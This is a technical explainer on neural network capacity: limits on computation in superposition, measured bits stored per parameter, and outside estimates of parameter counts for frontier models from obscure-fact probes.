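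Shi and colleagues explain that the difference comes from the tasks. "Compute the AND of every pair" is a single task, fully specified by the number of features. Random connections are good enough for it because the network doesn't have to encode a particular selection of pairs. Adler and Shavit's network has to handle any list in any order, so its parameters must record which list it has.

A layer can make an AND available with almost no additional parameters, but each arbitrary use of that AND requires parameters. Suppose a later layer needs a million chosen ANDs, each in a particular direction. Its weights have to pick out those million from the half trillion available, so they have to contain the bits that Adler and Shavit count.

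Adler and Shavit state that their theorem gives no minimum for any particular function. It shows that if one architecture must be able to compute every function in a family, almost all of those functions need long descriptions. A trained language model computes a single function, which could be one of the exceptions. The limit of order D²/log D therefore applies to an architecture that must cover the whole family, and a single network can exceed it if enough of its computations follow a regular pattern.

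Adler and Shavit suggest a way to extend the argument to language models. Suppose we shuffled the words of a training corpus in many different ways and trained the same architecture on each version. If any two sufficiently different shuffles produced models that behave differently, a corpus of r words would require on the order of r log r bits of parameters. They don't prove this premise, and it must be false for large corpora. Distinguishing all the orderings of a trillion words would take about 38 trillion bits, but Llama 3 70B's parameters hold only 1.1 trillion bits at 16 bits each, which means that many different shuffles must lead to the same model.

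The same point affects the ceiling N × b × u / c. Arbitrary computations, such as recalling unrelated facts, each need their own bits, so c can't be small. When computations follow a common rule, c can be close to zero for each, so the ceiling becomes very high. One could describe the all-pairs network as having half a trillion mechanisms or just one, and we can't tell from capacity which description is better.

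### Logic circuits with many layers

Hänni and colleagues also ask how a network could carry out computations longer than a single layer of ANDs. They consider Boolean circuits, which are layers of simple logic gates where each gate combines at most two outputs of the previous layer.

Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after every layer of gates. It takes slightly wrong values, pushes them back towards exact 0s and 1s, and encodes them again. Using only one network layer for each layer of gates fails because each layer adds some error to the readings and passes on the errors it received, possibly enlarged.

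This depends on requiring each stored feature's reading to be close to 0 or 1 on every input, which is also the requirement behind the k² widths for linear reading. A threshold that separates the inputs where a feature is on from those where it is off isn't enough. Hänni and colleagues construct two features that each have such a threshold but whose AND no following MLP layer can make separable in the same way, because the gap between "on" and "off" can be arbitrarily small.

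With error correction, a network of width of order m^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, can imitate a circuit with m gates per layer when at most k of them are on at once. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit and gives the right output on all but a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs. Equivalently, a network of width D can imitate a circuit with about D^(3/2)/k³ gates per layer.

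For 28,672 neurons, D^(3/2) is about 4.9 million. Dividing by k³ gives about 600,000 gates per layer when two are active. When ten are active, it gives about 4,900, fewer than the number of neurons. Constants and logarithmic factors could make these figures much larger or smaller. Shi and colleagues note that the published argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

D^(3/2) is below the D²/log D from the counting argument, so the two results are compatible. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their work may be far from real models. They assume that each feature takes one of two values and that only a few are active at a time, and they call it an open question whether a significant fraction of features in practice are sparse. They also say that their whole view of the computation could be "thoroughly confused".

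### Small networks inside a large one

A mechanism in a language model may well be more complicated than a logic gate. A more general construction embeds T small circuits, each an MLP with d neurons per layer, in one large MLP with D neurons per layer and the same number of layers. Any one input uses at most z of the circuits. If the circuits shared no neurons, the large network would have room for D/d of them.

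Each small circuit has d² weights per layer, and the large network has D². If the circuits are unrelated, counting parameters suggests that the number of circuits, T, can't be much larger than D²/d². Noise from the circuits sharing one network lowers this limit further.

The construction copies each neuron of a small circuit into S neurons of the large network. Copies of neurons from the same circuit never overlap, and two neurons from different circuits share at most one neuron of the large network. Averaging a circuit neuron's S copies reads its value and divides a stray signal in any one copy by S. The large network's weight matrix is the sum of contributions from all T circuits. Each contribution reads one circuit's neurons, applies that circuit's weights, and writes the results to the copies in the next layer.

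Noise first appears in the circuits that should be inactive. An active circuit puts its signal in neurons that inactive circuits also use. For any given pair of circuits, the chance of sharing a neuron is about S²d/D, and the stray signal has size 1/S, so the average squared error is about d/D. With z active circuits, each inactive circuit picks up an average squared error of about

z × d/D.

This would be harmless if the inactive circuits were really switched off. But their weights are still part of the matrix, so in the next layer they process this noise as if it were input and write the results to their own neurons, some of which belong to active circuits. There are almost T inactive circuits, each with an average squared error of zd/D, and a share d/D of each one's output reaches any given active circuit. The squared error that returns to an active circuit is therefore about

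T × (d/D) × (zd/D) = zTd²/D².

For the circuits to work, the average error must be well below 1, which limits T to order D²/(zd²). Noise also accumulates in the active circuits, so their squared error grows in proportion to the number of layers.

The calculation depends on stopping most of the noise before it spreads. Each circuit must not respond to small inputs while it is inactive, for example through a negative bias that keeps its ReLUs at 0. Noise can then pass only through neurons that some active circuit is using, which are a small fraction of the layer. Without this filter, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) at every layer. This factor is above 1 whenever circuits share neurons, because their combined neuron count, Td, is then larger than the network's, D.

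An earlier version of the argument was wrong about how errors pass from one layer to the next. It gave each circuit a random subspace of the residual stream, which overlapped slightly with every other circuit's subspace. Its noise calculation was correct for one layer, but over several layers the noise would have overwhelmed the signal. The repaired version confines each circuit to a small set of neurons. It reaches the same main conclusion, that the number of circuits grows with the number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors, rather than with the number of neurons.

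Some circuit can fail badly on some input even when the average error is small. Ruling this out requires bounding the largest error over all circuits and all combinations of z active circuits. There are roughly T^z combinations, and the largest squared error among that many random errors is about z log T times the typical squared error. Multiplying the typical squared error by this factor gives a worst-case limit on T of order D²/(z²d²), up to a logarithm.

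### Numbers for a width of 28,672

The next table applies both limits to circuits of width 4 in a layer with the MLP width of Llama 3 70B. The calculation drops all constants and logarithms. Without sharing, 7,168 circuits would fit.

| Active circuits z | Limit for average error, D²/(zd²) | Limit for worst-case error, D²/(z²d²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 million | 51 million |
| 10 | 5.1 million | 510,000 |
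| 50 | 1.0 million | 21,000 |
| 100 | 510,000 | 5,100 |

With 100 active circuits, the worst-case limit is 5,100 circuits, below the 7,168 that fit without any sharing. The network could still fit 7,168 by giving each circuit its own neurons, so sharing of this kind is no longer useful. The break-even point is about 85 active circuits, the square root of D/d.

If we restore the logarithm and take the worst-case condition to be z² × T × ln T × d²/D² = 1, the limit for ten active circuits drops from 510,000 to about 48,000, and the break-even point to about 28 active circuits. Even these figures overestimate what this construction can do, because the error must actually be well below 1. A better construction could exceed them, up to the limit set by the parameter count.

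It isn't obvious which of the two columns applies to a language model. A model can probably tolerate an occasional wrong result in a circuit, since training rewards good predictions on typical text, not perfect behaviour on every input. That favours the column for average error. But an error in one circuit can cause errors in others, as the following experiment shows.

### A hand-coded test

One test of this construction used a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and weights set by hand. It contained 557 circuits of width 4, a little more than twice the 250 that would fit without sharing neurons. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle five times in a row, but only if a separate on/off signal was 1.

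The circuits needed the on/off signal because a rotation alone turns a small noisy vector into another small noisy vector without suppressing it. Each circuit used two of its four neurons to pass this signal on. A single ReLU would have doubled any error in the signal at each layer, but the difference between two ReLUs forms a step that returns a signal with a small error to exactly 0 or 1.

The original embedding also had to change, because it assumed that the weights of different circuits are unrelated. All 557 circuits handled the on/off signal with the same weights, so their errors would have added up instead of partly cancelling. The revised embedding handles the circuits' average weights separately from each circuit's differences from that average, and adds negative weights to cancel the systematic part of the error.

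The average circuit was still useful after three of the five rotations, and after four if only one circuit was active. A circuit stops being useful once its error is as large as the vector it is rotating, because guessing the average answer would then do just as well. With one circuit active at a time, all 557 stayed useful through the first two rotations. With two active, all of them stayed useful only through the first rotation, and with three, at least one failed on the first rotation.

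The error formulas were accurate while the errors were small. Once the noise in an inactive circuit's on/off signal exceeded the step's threshold, the circuit partly switched on. This let noise into more neurons, which switched on more circuits, and the errors grew much faster than the formulas predicted.

For this network, D²/d² is 62,500, and the worst-case limit for three active circuits is about 6,900, ignoring constants and logarithms. The test failed in the worst case with only 557 circuits, so the simple formula overestimated the worst-case limit by a factor of more than 12. The network had no active error correction beyond the step in the on/off signal. Adding some might keep the circuits working for more layers, but adding many more circuits would be much harder.

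The formulas held up best when T(d/D)² stayed below about 0.004. At a width of 1,000, that threshold allows 250 circuits, the same number as without sharing, so the small test could hardly show a benefit. If the same threshold applied at a width of 28,672, the layer could hold about 206,000 circuits, 29 times as many as without sharing. This is a long extrapolation from a single small network, but it illustrates why superposition could be worthwhile in large models even though it barely works in small ones.

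All of these figures are for independent circuits, and a model may need fewer of those than its apparent abilities suggest. For example, it could recall both "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "Italy's capital is Rome" using one set of neurons that responds to either prompt and outputs "Rome".

### Avoiding noise altogether

*Ping pong computation in superposition* raises doubts about any design that allows noise between layers. Neural networks can magnify small errors enormously, so the constants hidden in asymptotic formulas may be very large. The post instead gives an error-free construction for the case where exactly one circuit is active.

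The construction divides the layer into blocks of neurons and assigns a pair of blocks to each circuit. The input includes a label for the pair. At each step, this label puts a large negative bias on every block except the one that should receive the signal, so all other neurons stay at 0. The signal moves back and forth between the two blocks, and the weights from one block to the other compute the circuit's next layer. Since every pair of blocks has its own connecting weights, the number of circuits grows with the square of the number of blocks, and 100 blocks give about 10,000 pairs. The labels need some extra neurons, and the network needs extra layers to load the input and unload the result.

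This comes close to the number of circuits that parameter counting allows, but it works only for one active circuit and doesn't extend directly to more. A comment on the post describes a loophole in which the code that represents a circuit's input also contains a description of the circuit's weights. The network would then need only a general-purpose emulator that runs whatever circuit is described, and the number of circuits would no longer depend on the network's size. In a real model, those descriptions would have to be stored in the parameters, so a fair count has to include the bits used to encode the inputs.

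## How many bits a parameter holds

The counting limits on computation and the ceiling N × b × u / c both depend on b, the number of bits each parameter holds. A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits of information. It may hold far less, because changing its last few digits usually has almost no effect on the network's behavior. Researchers measure how much trained networks hold in practice by training them on data whose information content is known exactly, then checking how much of it they retained.

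### The bits in one fact

The information in a fact depends on how many alternatives it rules out. Suppose a program invents a person and picks a birth date at random from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days. There are 67,200 possible dates, so naming one takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16.04 bits.

A network that has never met this person can do no better than give every date a probability of 1/67,200. If training raises the probability of the right date to q, someone who has the network needs only −log₂ q further bits to pin the date down. The network has therefore stored

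16.04 + log₂ q bits.

That is all 16.04 bits when q is 1, and 15.04 bits when q is one half. The method gives credit for partial knowledge and doesn't require looking inside the network.

The random choice matters because a network could predict data that followed a pattern without storing it. And if the data was fixed in advance, someone could build it into the architecture and need no trained parameters.

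### Two bits from synthetic biographies

The best-known figure comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which generated whole biographies this way. Each invented person also has a gender (1 bit), a birth city from a list of 200 (7.6 bits), a university from 300 (8.2), a major from 100 (6.6) and an employer from 263 (8.0). Including the birth date, the total is 47.6 bits. The text also gives the city where the person works, which adds no information because the employer determines it. Choosing a million names from 160 million possible ones adds about 7.3 bits per person, so a dataset of a million people contains about 55 million bits.

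A program then wrote the biographies in English from randomly chosen sentence templates. The score counts only the names and attributes, because predicting the template wording doesn't require knowing anything about the people. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the best models held at least 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. When the facts amounted to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of them.

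The models could also use what they had stored. After further training on questions about half of the people, they answered questions about the other half. Accuracy dropped noticeably only in models at the edge of their capacity.

With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Models with the gated MLPs used in Llama stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2 at 100 exposures, but about the same at 1,000. The 1-bit figure therefore seems to reflect learning speed more than capacity.

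### Precision, experts and junk data

Developers often round a model's parameters to fewer bits after training, a process called quantisation. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, even in models holding 2 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. They used one rounding method and suggest that good 4-bit models may need quantisation during training, so 0.7 is not a limit for 4-bit models in general.

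They also tested a mixture-of-experts design, which models like Kimi K2 use, by replacing each MLP with 32 small experts so that the model used only 8.8 per cent of its parameters on any one token. Capacity per parameter fell by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000 exposures and 1.5 with 100. It would have fallen about elevenfold if inactive experts stored nothing useful. This supports using the total number of parameters for N, with b at perhaps 1.5 instead of 2, but Kimi K2 uses only about 3 per cent of its parameters on a token, which is well outside the range they tested.

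Junk data had the largest effect on capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, which were biographies drawn from 100 million other people, so few of them appeared more than once in training. With 100 exposures to the useful facts, the model's capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, capacity was still slightly below the level reached with 100 exposures and no junk.

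The models learned a negligible amount about the junk people, so the junk mainly slowed the learning of everything else rather than filling up the model. Junk that repeated the same thousand people did no harm. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Web text contains plenty of one-off trivia, so a real model may fall well short of the capacity measured on clean data.

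### 3.6 bits from random tokens

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens instead of text. Each sequence has 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. No sequence helps to predict another, so a model that predicts the training sequences better than chance must have stored something about them.

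Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of such sequences. The models stored small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual models at 16-bit precision ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter, with a mean of 3.51. Training at 32-bit precision raised the mean only to 3.83, so almost none of the extra bits went into storage. They call their figures lower bounds because training may not find the best parameters.

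Memorisation is harder to measure in real text than in random tokens, because a model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" correctly may have memorised the answer or may be able to multiply. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has 50 bits of "unintended memorisation", their term for information about the passage beyond what general knowledge supplies. If the trained model needs 220 bits, the count is zero. For random tokens, the reference is the uniform distribution.

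On web text, their models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When trained on more data than they had capacity to memorise, they memorised passages less and performed better on new text. How a trained model divides its capacity between memorising passages and handling new text is part of utilisation, not b.

The paper covers models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the 3.6-bit figure comes from models of about 100,000 to 20 million. The paper uses the larger models to test a formula that predicts, from the ratio of capacity to dataset size, how well an outsider can tell whether a passage was in the training data. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on three datasets, and the measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. These results are indirect evidence that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size, but they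 don't measure b at that size.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-token test on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also tested adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while the rest of the model stays frozen. These held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, depending on their size and position. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one on the MLPs held 3.06 bits per parameter and the one on the attention parts held 2.03.

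One test by Tan and colleagues shows that a low measurement can reflect a limit on a network's outputs rather than on how much it can store. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored just 0.71 bits per parameter, but the network's outputs were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2 per cent. When they let training adjust a single number that scaled those outputs, the measurement rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, higher than for an ordinary pretrained network with the same adjustment. The initial low result is therefore weak evidence that storage relies on features the network has already learned.

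### Counting every parameter

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report a result in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that seems to rule out any fixed number of bits per parameter. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with one token for each entity and each relation. For each set of facts, they searched for the narrowest model that got every fact right, allowing up to 40,000 exposures per fact and tuning the training settings extensively. As the number of facts increased from 45 to 49,920, the required width rose only from about 3 to 19. The width grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the number of facts a model could memorise grew exponentially with its width.

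The embedding table explains most of this. It holds one row of numbers for every token, and in this experiment more facts meant more entities and therefore more rows. The largest dataset has 16,640 entities and 3 relations, so at width 19 the table has about 316,000 parameters. The rest of the model has 4,617. Each fact selects one entity out of 16,640, which takes 14.02 bits, and all the facts together contain 700,000 bits. Dividing by the full parameter count gives

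700,000 / 321,000 ≈ 2.18 bits per parameter.

The figure stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 over the six largest datasets. Dividing by the 4,617 parameters alone would give 152 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table.

In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities and relations. With 9,216 entities and one relation, the model needed a width of 6. With 144 entities and 64 relations, it needed a width of 46. That works out to about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second. The two networks have very different shapes, with widths that differ nearly eightfold, but their bits per parameter differ by less than a fifth. This is good evidence that b is meaningful and not an accident of one design.

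The number of bits a parameter holds still varies between architectures. OLMo-3, a more recent architecture than GPT-2, memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of about 14. OLMo-3 therefore stored about 5.3 bits per parameter if it used one embedding table for both input and output, as the GPT-2 version did, or about 2.7 if it used two.

In theory a parameter could hold far more. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that about √N parameters are enough to memorise N labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. A million arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so the 1,000 or so parameters memorising them would each have to hold about 1,000 bits, which is more than any number format in ordinary use can store.

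### Why the figures differ

Two recent studies found less than 1 bit per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) estimated between 0.5 and 1 bit, using models trained on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured 0.785 bits on random labels.

| Measurement | Data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
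|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Synthetic biographies | Partial knowledge of names and attributes | 2.0 to 2.3 at the peak |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Synthetic biographies | The same | About 1 at the peak |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | Any improvement over chance | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model trained | Random tokens | Any improvement over chance | 3.95 |
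| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | Random triples | Only complete datasets, with no errors | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bits, some sequences far more common than others | Sequences with at least 90 per cent of bits right | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Net improvement over chance | 0.8 |

The low figures have fairly clear causes. Nguyen and colleagues showed their models some sequences far more often than others, as happens with real text, and by the end of training the 12-layer models had seen the rarest sequence only about 40 times. Their criterion is also coarse. They credit a sequence with all 100 bits once the model gets 90 per cent of them right, which can overstate storage, since a model that makes 10 errors in unpredictable places has stored only about 53 bits. Sequences just below the threshold get no credit, which lowers the estimate.

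Song and Ye used networks of only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. They trained them with strong weight decay, which shrinks the parameters towards zero, and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both methods discourage memorisation. Song and Ye describe their values as the storage achieved under these conditions, not as an upper limit for the architecture.

The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits is harder to explain, and the number of times a model sees each sequence doesn't seem to account for it. Morris and colleagues showed each sequence tens of thousands of times when the dataset was about as large as the model could hold. But Tan and colleagues reached 3.04 bits with at most a few hundred exposures per sequence, and Basareh and colleagues stayed near 2 with up to 40,000.

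Different definitions of capacity probably account for some of the gap between estimates. One of Tan and colleagues' adapters, on a half-billion-parameter model, retained 93 per cent of the information in 1,600 sequences, or about 1.9 bits per trained parameter. On 3,200 sequences it retained only 54 per cent, but that was 2.2 bits per parameter. Both results would have failed a test that requires perfect recall, like that of Basareh and colleagues. Allen-Zhu and Li give partial credit, but their models had to find a fact from a name across many different wordings, and the score excludes the bits the models used to learn English. None of these experiments varied only the type of data, so how much each difference contributes is still a guess.

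### From stored facts to mechanisms

All of these experiments count arbitrary data that a network can reproduce. One mechanism can serve many facts, so a capacity in facts does not convert directly into a number of mechanisms. In the largest model of Basareh and colleagues, the 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table handle all 49,920 facts. Even at 32 bits each, these parameters hold fewer than 148,000 bits, or about 3 per fact, and it takes 14 bits to specify an answer. They therefore cannot store a separate answer to each question and must apply a shared procedure to the rows of the table.

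Nguyen and colleagues found a similar split between the MLP and attention. They trained a one-layer transformer on one set of random sequences and then on another, and it forgot the first. When they restored the old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights, recall of the first set rose above chance again. The MLP stored the sequences, and attention supplied information about which sequence was in progress, in a form that worked for both sets. This shared attention mechanism also made later memorisation faster. The largest one-layer model learned some new sequences after seeing them once.

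A mechanism can also make it unnecessary to store answers. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, in which the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. For the prime 113, a table of all 12,656 answers contains about 86,000 bits. The smallest models that got nearly every answer right, including the half not seen in training, had slightly fewer than 55,000 parameters. Song and Ye estimate that a network of that size can store about 43,000 bits, so the models must have found a rule that takes less space than the table.

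A model could recall many more facts than it has mechanisms. The measurements put capacity at about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and that capacity has to hold both the mechanisms and any facts the model has memorised.

Using that budget assumes that training stores mechanisms in weights about as efficiently as it stores random data, which nobody has shown. The measured b counts only the data retrieved, not the information that specifies the retrieval machinery, so the weights hold somewhat more than b × N bits. The only strict limit is the precision of the parameters, usually 16 bits each, which would raise the ceiling by a factor of 4 to 8.

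### How far the measurements reach

The largest models whose total capacity has been measured directly are Allen-Zhu and Li's, with half a billion parameters. Llama 3 70B is about 140 times larger, and Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, is about 2,000 times larger. Morris and colleagues' random-token measurements stop at 20 million parameters, and Kimi K2 is about 50,000 times larger than that. Tan and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they trained only an adapter with 1.15 million.

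Measuring a frontier model's capacity directly would take an extremely large amount of computation. A larger model needs more facts to fill it, and training on each fact takes more computation, so the total computation grows with the square of the model's size. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's larger runs, which trained a model of about 255 million parameters on data about 10 million people, took 64 GPUs eight and a half days. Filling a dense trillion-parameter model the same way would take about 15 million times as much computation.

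The case for extrapolating is that capacity grew in proportion to size in every measurement, from thousands of parameters to hundreds of millions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) relies on this pattern to infer the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual knowledge. If the pattern holds for larger models, Llama 3 70B can store 140 to 280 billion bits, at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Kimi K2 can store about 1.5 to 4 trillion bits, allowing for the lower capacity per parameter of mixture-of-experts models. An upper limit on the number of mechanisms should use the higher end of the range, because too low a value of b could put the limit below the true number.

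## How many parameters frontier models have

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can count them. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't disclose their models' sizes, so outsiders have to infer N from the models' prices, speed or factual knowledge.

### Published counts

The largest open-weight models of 2026 have between one and three trillion parameters and use only a small share of them for any one token.

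| Model | Total parameters | Active on one token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Even published figures can change slightly. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gave 49 billion active parameters for the October preview of Mistral Large 4, while Mistral AI now lists 52 billion. This 6 per cent difference hardly matters for a capacity estimate. The previous model in the series had 675 billion parameters in total, according to Mistral (2025).

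The developer's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also gives the dimensions of both DeepSeek models. V4-Pro has 61 layers, a residual width of 7,168 and 384 experts to choose from in each layer, all the same as in Kimi K2. Its experts are 3,072 neurons wide instead of 2,048, which accounts for most of the difference in size. By the same arithmetic as for Kimi K2, the experts hold about 1.55 trillion of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters. V4-Flash has 43 layers, a residual width of 4,096 and 256 experts per layer, each 2,048 neurons wide. Both models also have one shared expert per layer.

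### Total, active and expert width

The ceiling N × b × u / c uses the total parameter count, and evidence from real models supports this choice. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI asked 41 open mixture-of-experts models the same factual questions. The total count explained 67 per cent of the variation in their scores, while the active count explained 41 per cent.

That gap overstates the difference. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out that most of the active counts lay between 10 and 40 billion, and that such a narrow range by itself lowers the percentage. They prefer to compare how well each count predicts a model's score. On the first version of the data, the typical error in the inferred size was a factor of 1.49 with total counts and 1.69 with active counts.

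DeepSeek's own tests also suggest that knowledge doesn't scale with the number of active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model has world knowledge comparable to V4-Pro's with at most 16 billion active parameters, about a third as many as V4-Pro. But the newer model also had more diverse training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The active parameter count limits how much computation a model can apply to one token. In each layer, V4-Pro sends a token through six chosen experts and one shared expert, which together have 21,504 neurons. That is fewer than the 28,672 in one MLP of Llama 3 70B, although V4-Pro has 23 times as many parameters in total. A long text can use much more of the model than a single token, because different tokens go to different experts.

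Interference between circuits in the MLPs depends on the width of one expert. An expert that the model doesn't choose outputs nothing, so its circuits add no noise, and circuits in different experts share no neurons. With circuits of width 4 and one active at a time, the earlier limit for average error, D²/(zd²), gives about 590,000 circuits for an expert 3,072 neurons wide, or 227 million for the 385 experts in a layer. Treating the whole layer as one MLP with 1.18 million neurons would give 87 billion, which is 385 times too many. But the experts write to the same residual stream, so interference between their outputs still depends on the residual width of 7,168.

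### Inferring size from obscure facts

Outsiders can estimate the size of a closed model by working backwards from its price and speed to the hardware that runs it. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know the hardware, the numerical precision or how many requests the company processes together.

Bojie Li's method instead relies on the tendency of larger models to know more obscure facts. It starts with 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning. An easy one is what the capital of Norway is, a harder one is when Hunan Normal University was founded, and one of the hardest is which river the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into. Of these questions, 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author.

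Bojie Li uses six models of increasing ability to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The last tier contains questions that none of the six can answer. Li discards questions that a smaller model gets right and a larger one gets wrong, since these are often ambiguous.

In the current version of the method, a model's score A is its average share of correct answers over the seven tiers. Wrong answers and refusals both count as zero. Fitting a line to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, gives

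A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N in billions) + 0.242.

So a model with ten times as many parameters typically scores about 16 percentage points higher. Solving the equation for N gives an estimate of a closed model's size. GPT-5.5 scored 0.826, and (0.826 − 0.242)/0.159 is 3.67, so the estimate is 10^3.67 billion, or about 4.7 trillion parameters. A score five percentage points higher would roughly double the estimate.

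To test the method, Bojie Li removed one open model at a time, refitted the line and estimated the missing model's size. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of two. But the method estimated 490 billion parameters for NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B, and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Li used the test errors to calculate a 90 per cent interval that extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

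This interval is probably too narrow for closed models. Li left out open models that refused unusually often or had lost knowledge in later training. This screening required knowing the models' true sizes, so nobody can do it for closed models.

The method also provides no strict lower limit on N, although the argument behind it starts from one. A founding year contains about 9 bits, so 1,400 such answers contain roughly 12,600 bits. About 6,300 parameters could hold that much at 2 bits each. The estimates depend entirely on the assumption that closed models learn obscure facts at about the same rate, for their size, as the open models used to fit the line.

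### Why the estimates changed

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and that number spread widely on Twitter. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis and found two serious problems. About 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several researchers or places shared a name. The scoring also differed from the paper's description.

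The original scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer. If a model's score in a tier fell below zero, the code replaced it with zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess often, so this raised their scores much more than those of large models. That flattened the fitted line, so a given high score corresponded to a larger estimated size. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters.

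Bojie Li then published a revised version that removes 89 flawed questions and no longer penalises wrong answers, so scores can't be negative. The next table shows how much the estimates changed. All sizes are in trillions of parameters, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Model | First version | Sturb and LawrenceC | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–29) | 1.5 (0.26–8.3) | 4.7 (1.5–15) |
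| GPT-5 | 4.1 (1.4–12) | 1.3 (0.23–7.6) | 2.0 (0.61–6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 (1.3–12) | 1.1 (0.20–6.5) | 0.74 (0.23–2.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 (0.58–5.2) | 0.66 (0.12–3.8) | 0.77 (0.24–2.5) |

The revised version also estimates 3.5 trillion parameters for Claude Fable 5 and 3.0 trillion for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It leaves out the Gemini 3 models because Li used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort the questions, which inflates that model's score.

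The fit to open models doesn't show which scoring rule is right for closed ones. In the revised paper, Li tried penalties from zero to two points per wrong answer while still replacing negative tier scores with zero. The line fitted the open models about equally well each time, with R² between 0.91 and 0.94. But as the penalty increased, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning rose from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion parameters, and the estimate for GPT-4.1 fell from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. The estimates moved in opposite directions because Claude models often refuse to answer when they are unsure, while GPT-4.1 nearly always guesses.

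Sturb and LawrenceC consider the basic idea sound, but they warn against treating their own estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters as the size of GPT-5.5. Before the revision, Bojie Li replied to them that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revision improves the questions and simplifies the scoring, but it still has trouble with models that behave differently from those used to fit the line.

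### Refusals, training and distillation

Refusals make a model look smaller than it is. Without extended reasoning, the estimates for four successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, are 0.89, 1.3, 0.54 and 0.24 trillion parameters. Li attributes the drop to the later versions refusing more often, which seems much more likely than Anthropic having cut the model to less than a fifth of its size in two releases. Refusals also rose sharply between two earlier Claude models, from 15 per cent of the questions in the fifth tier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85 per cent for its successor, Sonnet 4.

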